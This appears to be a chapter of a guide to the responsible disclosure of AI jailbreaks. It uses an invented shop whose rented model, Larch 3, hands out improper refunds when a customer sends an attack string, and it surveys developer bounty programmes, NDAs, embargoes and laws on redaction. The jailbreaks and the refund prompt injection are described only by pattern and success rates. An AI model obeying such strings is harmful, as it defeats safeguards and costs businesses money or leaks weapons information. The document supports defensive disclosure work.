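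A board can reasonably act before anyone has checked the evidence if the emergency measure is easy to undo and the examination starts straight away. It should name the reviewer in the same decision and set a date on which the measure ends unless the board renews it. It should also write down which result would end the measure early. For the shop, this could be 59 attempts with each wording and no late refund, or a working date check in the payment code.

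## Giving the prompt to developers, governments and the public

The shop can repair its own payment code, but it can't repair Larch 3, the model it rents. The model's developer needs the attack string to do that, so the shop has to share it. The usual arrangement is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable. The period of silence in between is called an embargo.

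### The order of steps

1. Find every affected developer. The shop's tester puts two other models behind test copies of the assistant, with invented orders. The string gets no refunds from one of them in 20 conversations, but gets 5 from Rowan 2 (also invented), a model that anyone can download. Both Larch's developer and Rowan's therefore need to know. Testing a hosted model leaves the string in its developer's logs, so the custodian should enter each such test on the register. Nobody should try the string on another shop's live assistant, which could be a crime.
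2. Choose a secure channel. The first message should name the product and the kind of harm and ask for a safe way to send the rest. If the developer offers only an email address, the tester can encrypt the file and give the password by telephone. The tester should also read the terms before joining a bounty programme, because an agreement with one developer may forbid a warning to another.
3. Send the minimum needed to reproduce the result. For the refund, that means the string, the model version, the settings, a short set of system instructions, the counts, the scoring rule and one line of the payment log. The tester keeps back a few reworded versions.
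4. Agree an embargo with an end date.
5. Retest the repair with the original string and with the versions the developer hasn't seen.
6. Decide what to publish. The attack pattern and the counts can usually come out when the embargo ends, even if the string can't.

An agreement between the shop and Larch's developer might read:

> The shop will not publish anything about finding SHOP-014 before 22 February 2027. From that date it may publish the attack pattern, the counts and the result of the retest, whether or not the developer has finished a repair. The developer will tell the shop by 30 November whether it can reproduce the finding. Either side may warn another affected developer or a government testing body in confidence. If the message appears in public, each side will tell the other within a day. The shop will give two weeks' notice before it releases the message itself.

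This gives the developer about three months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an embargo of a few months as the older norm in software security. A developer that hosts its own model might need less time. Setting a fixed date matters more than the length of the embargo, because without a date the developer could call the repair unfinished for years.

Many findings don't need an embargo. For example, a prompt that makes the shop's assistant write rude poems would hardly justify a three-month embargo. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and of severe safeguard failures involving cyberattacks or biology. The policy puts most other failures of behaviour in a separate category. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if, among other conditions, a specific, feasible fix exists.

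A government official who only has to decide whether to warn other retailers can use the attack pattern and the counts. A government laboratory that will rerun the attack needs the exact prompt. Before sending it, the tester should ask whether a public-records law could force its release, and should then send it directly to the laboratory, not through a minister's office. The developer and the laboratory should get the same file, because the dispute over Fable 5 showed how hard it is to resolve a disagreement when people may have seen different evidence.

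### Where developers accept jailbreaks

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both pay for universal jailbreaks that get biological weapons information out of their models, and require finders to apply first and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the reward. In the earlier round, a single prompt had to get answers to five biology questions, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, completions, findings and communications from that round under a non-disclosure agreement.

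Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted testers a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the live safeguards. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic opened a separate programme for Fable 5 when it published the CJS scale. The programme's terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, are much looser.

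| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| What the finder may publish | Nothing about the finding, under the April terms | That the programme exists and that they took part | The finding, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
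| Telling another developer about the same jailbreak | Unclear | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |

Most other jailbreaks fall outside these programmes. OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety problems, which excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The scam email might qualify if it worked that often against an OpenAI product. The refund string wouldn't qualify, even if OpenAI had made the shop's assistant, because the customer is the attacker and it worked in only 35% of conversations.

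Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general security bounty too, but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to repeat the result. This slightly weakens the claim by Barton-Cooper and Gleave that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak. But it isn't clear that Anthropic's promises to people who report security flaws, such as a reply within three working days and protection from legal action, cover jailbreaks sent to that address.

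Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the program excluded jailbreaks and that Google asked people to report them through its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a form for unlawful content and a thumbs-down button with a few labels. The button gave no acknowledgement, and neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

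Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) invites reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta explicitly excludes jailbreaks.

xAI pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its products, but directs jailbreaks to its safety team's email address. In xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises to take every report seriously. Barton-Cooper used the safety address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

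One unanswered email doesn't prove that xAI ignored the report, since somebody may have fixed the flaw without writing back. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is under way, so they can't judge how long to stay silent.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks or require silence

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the bounty programme. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because the programme pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fully fixing them may be impossible.

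The argument about sessions works for the rude poem but not for a chemical weapon, whose victims never used the model. Duplicates are a real problem, because a bounty that paid for every new wording would encourage people to submit the same attack repeatedly. Anthropic limits this problem by paying only for novel universal jailbreaks, though somebody still has to judge what is novel. Even if Google can't fix every jailbreak, it can fix a dangerous one that somebody has reported.

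These are mostly reasons not to pay for jailbreaks, and they don't justify leaving finders without a proper way to submit them. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have real harmful effects and planned grants for selected researchers to study them.

Google also had trouble reproducing reports about its AI products. Even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough, and staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the failure happened only once in a hundred attempts. An annex with the exact prompt text, the model version, and the number of attempts and successes would prevent some of this confusion.

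OpenAI used to give a similar reason for its exclusions. In an older copy of its rules on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, it wrote that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. It now pays for some of them, though less than for the best conventional findings. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a new maximum payout more than three times the top reward for a biology jailbreak.

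The companies say less about why they need NDAs. Anthropic says it needs them to protect the programme's confidentiality, and the information it keeps secret includes the test questions and details of the classifiers. Both are sensible to protect, because a list of dangerous biology questions or a description of how the filters work could help a malicious reader. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm.

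None of this explains why a finder can't say that a jailbreak existed, even a year after it was fixed. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, but it may itself publish whatever they submit. For the AI flaws it does accept, Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but doesn't try to control what finders disclose.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect developers' reputations more than public safety. They point out that the agreements don't clearly permit telling a government or a second developer about a jailbreak, even if it works on both companies' models. They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government had just forced it to withdraw Fable 5, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. Biological harm may be worse and harder to undo, which would justify stricter secrecy before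 the developer fixes a jailbreak but is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy afterwards.

Both critics find jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from the changes they want, but they also have direct experience of the system. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers, and he reports that even his organisation gets uneven treatment: developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

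Strict terms may also lead researchers to take their findings elsewhere. Some publish their jailbreaks on social media instead of accepting such terms, and one commenter quoted in the essay was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also sell it to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned of this risk where legitimate, well-paid channels don't exist.

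### Liability as a reason to ignore reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of a danger could later help injured people prove negligence. They infer that a company has a reason not to acknowledge a jailbreak report. As evidence that liability worries developers, they mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism.

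That shows concern about lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a report because of that concern. A small safety team with too many reports to handle would also leave some unanswered. Ignoring a report could also increase a company's legal risk, because the finder still has a dated copy and a court might judge the company more harshly for doing nothing after a warning.

The shop's tester can make a report harder to lose by asking for a named contact and a case number, and by keeping a record of every message. The covering letter should report only what the test found. If it accuses the developer of negligence, a lawyer will probably answer it, and it may never reach an engineer.

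Finders also have legal worries. Probing for harmful answers may break a developer's usage rules, and a promise not to sue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the published testing rules. They also want finders to be able to report anonymously and still discuss the fix with the developer.

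### Alternatives, operating and proposed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing NDAs rather than abolishing them. Finders would still have to keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but they could describe the work at a high level once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable disclosure period had passed. They could also report to governments and other affected developers. A developer could adopt this proposal by changing a few clauses. The shop's agreement with Larch's developer already works much like this.

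They also propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would accept reports all year. It would verify each finder's identity, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, and release figures on how long repairs took. The coordination centre that Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 would also handle developers' requests for more time.

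A clearinghouse would save finders from negotiating with each company separately. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. It could reduce this danger by deleting prompts after repairs, or by keeping only descriptions and hashes while developers kept the prompts themselves. If developers paid for it, outsiders would want to know that a developer couldn't influence the grades.

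Nobody has built the full version for AI, but parts of it exist. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, launched in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that a finder must fill in six fields and can answer up to 30. The tool then produces a standard file and suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive it. It asks about child sexual abuse material at the start and sends the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

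At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A tester who selects a dozen recipients therefore shouldn't assume that all of them know about the flaw. As with any widely shared form, the tester should enter only the attack pattern and offer the exact prompt separately to whoever confirms they will work on a fix.

FLARE-AI connects to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security team review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue and publish a note about it. CERT/CC is the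 most established part of this system, but it still needs developers to cooperate, and listing a flaw in the catalogue doesn't force them to fix it.

The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement that lets member firms share information about jailbreaks and fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others. The agreement is between companies, so the shop's tester should still contact each affected developer.

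0DIN, another service already operating, accepts jailbreaks of widely used commercial and open-source models from several developers. Before submitting a jailbreak there, a finder should ask when the model's developer will hear about it and whether the finder may warn anyone else.

### What the law lets developers redact

California, New York and the EU expect developers of the most advanced AI models to publish some safety information and withhold some. These rules apply to those developers, not to businesses that rent the models or to independent testers.

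California's SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Redacting a working jailbreak would easily qualify as protecting public safety or cybersecurity.

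SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and exempts those reports from public-records requests. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone misuses it would not normally count, because the definition mostly covers actual harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further on record-keeping. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law, including on redaction. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many older summaries describe the original text, so a developer should check its retention schedule against the amended one.

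Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models. They also publish a summary if the public needs information to assess or reduce the risks, but they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The full report includes sample inputs and outputs from the developer's evaluations, so it could contain a working jailbreak and the answer it produced. A developer should mark those samples clearly and ask the AI Office how to send them.

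The code also commits signatories to a disclosure procedure under which they can't delay or block an independent external evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days, except where publication would materially increase the risk. A participant in a private bounty may not count as such an evaluator. If one does, a permanent ban on discussing repaired jailbreaks would be hard to reconcile with the code.

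A red team can follow California's rule on explaining redactions even if the rule doesn't apply to it. The shop's public summary could state, "We have left out the message used in the test because it still works on some systems." Readers would then know what was missing and why, and could ask later whether the reason still applied.

### When the string can come out

A tester can usually release a prompt if every affected system has been fixed, the prompt is already public, or it adds no danger. Testers can easily claim any of these too early.

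"Every affected system" includes rival models on which the string worked and old versions that a developer still runs for some business customers. Suppose the shop's date check works on 4 December and Larch's developer repairs the current model in January. If forty other retailers still use the old build, the string could cost them money. The tester can't see those customers, so the shop has to ask the developer in writing whether anyone still uses the affected build.

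A string counts as public only if strangers can find that exact text. A forum post about the general technique isn't enough. A tester who repeats a public string should still leave out any recent success rate until the developer has fixed the flaw. The developer may still need a report, since people can circulate a jailbreak for months without telling the company. One aim of Anthropic's biology bounty is to attract reports of jailbreaks that are already public.

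A jailbreak prompt adds no danger if an attacker could get the same result as easily without it. Bounty programmes apply a similar test when they decide what to pay for. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

But a finding that earns no bounty isn't necessarily safe to publish. A universal jailbreak that gets nothing worse than textbook chemistry from today's model might get much more useful information from next year's if the developer hasn't fixed the underlying weakness. The argument that publication adds no danger is therefore stronger for a narrow jailbreak, such as one that produces rude poems, than for a universal one.

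If an embargo ends before the developer has fixed the problem, the shop can publish the pattern and the counts, name the developer, and alert regulators and other customers. It should release the string only as a last resort, because other retailers, who had no part in the delay, are the most likely to lose money. If the developer says the finding is false, an independent reviewer can rerun the test and publish the result without the string.

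The custodian should record the reason for any release. They should also check the file first, because answers that explain how to make weapons stay restricted even when the prompt is released.

### Downloadable models

A repair to Rowan 2 won't reach the copies that retailers have already downloaded. There may be no list of those retailers, so the only way to warn all of them is to warn the public.

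The shop can do this for the refund finding without revealing much. It can advise retailers to check the purchase date in their payment code, which protects them whichever model they use and doesn't depend on anyone else fixing anything. The shop's embargo with Larch's developer runs until 22 February, so it should ask the developer to let this advice go out sooner, as a general recommendation that doesn't mention an attack.

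Some companies run downloadable models on their own servers and rent out access. They can put a filter in front of the model, so they may need the jailbreak prompt even though they didn't build the model. Longpre and Appel say flaw reports should also go to hosting services and the sites that distribute models. A distribution site can put a warning on the model's download page or point users to a safer version.

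None of this works well when the harm comes from information the model can provide. If a jailbreak gets useful weapons information out of Rowan 2, someone running a private copy faces no date check and can leave out the filter. A skilled person may also be able to retrain the model to stop refusing, and then wouldn't need a jailbreak. The jailbreak prompt mostly helps people who can download a model but can't retrain it, so withholding it keeps the weapons information from some of them.

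People who build filters or test the next version of the model could still get the prompt from a controlled store like the one MLCommons keeps, after a check on who they are and what they plan to do. The custodian should review every year whether to keep withholding the prompt, instead of promising a release date.

The most likely reason to eventually release a string is that it no longer adds any danger. The refund string could reach that point when hardly any shop still lets Rowan 2 pay refunds without a date check. The weapons jailbreak might reach it when a newer downloadable model gives the same answers to a plain request.
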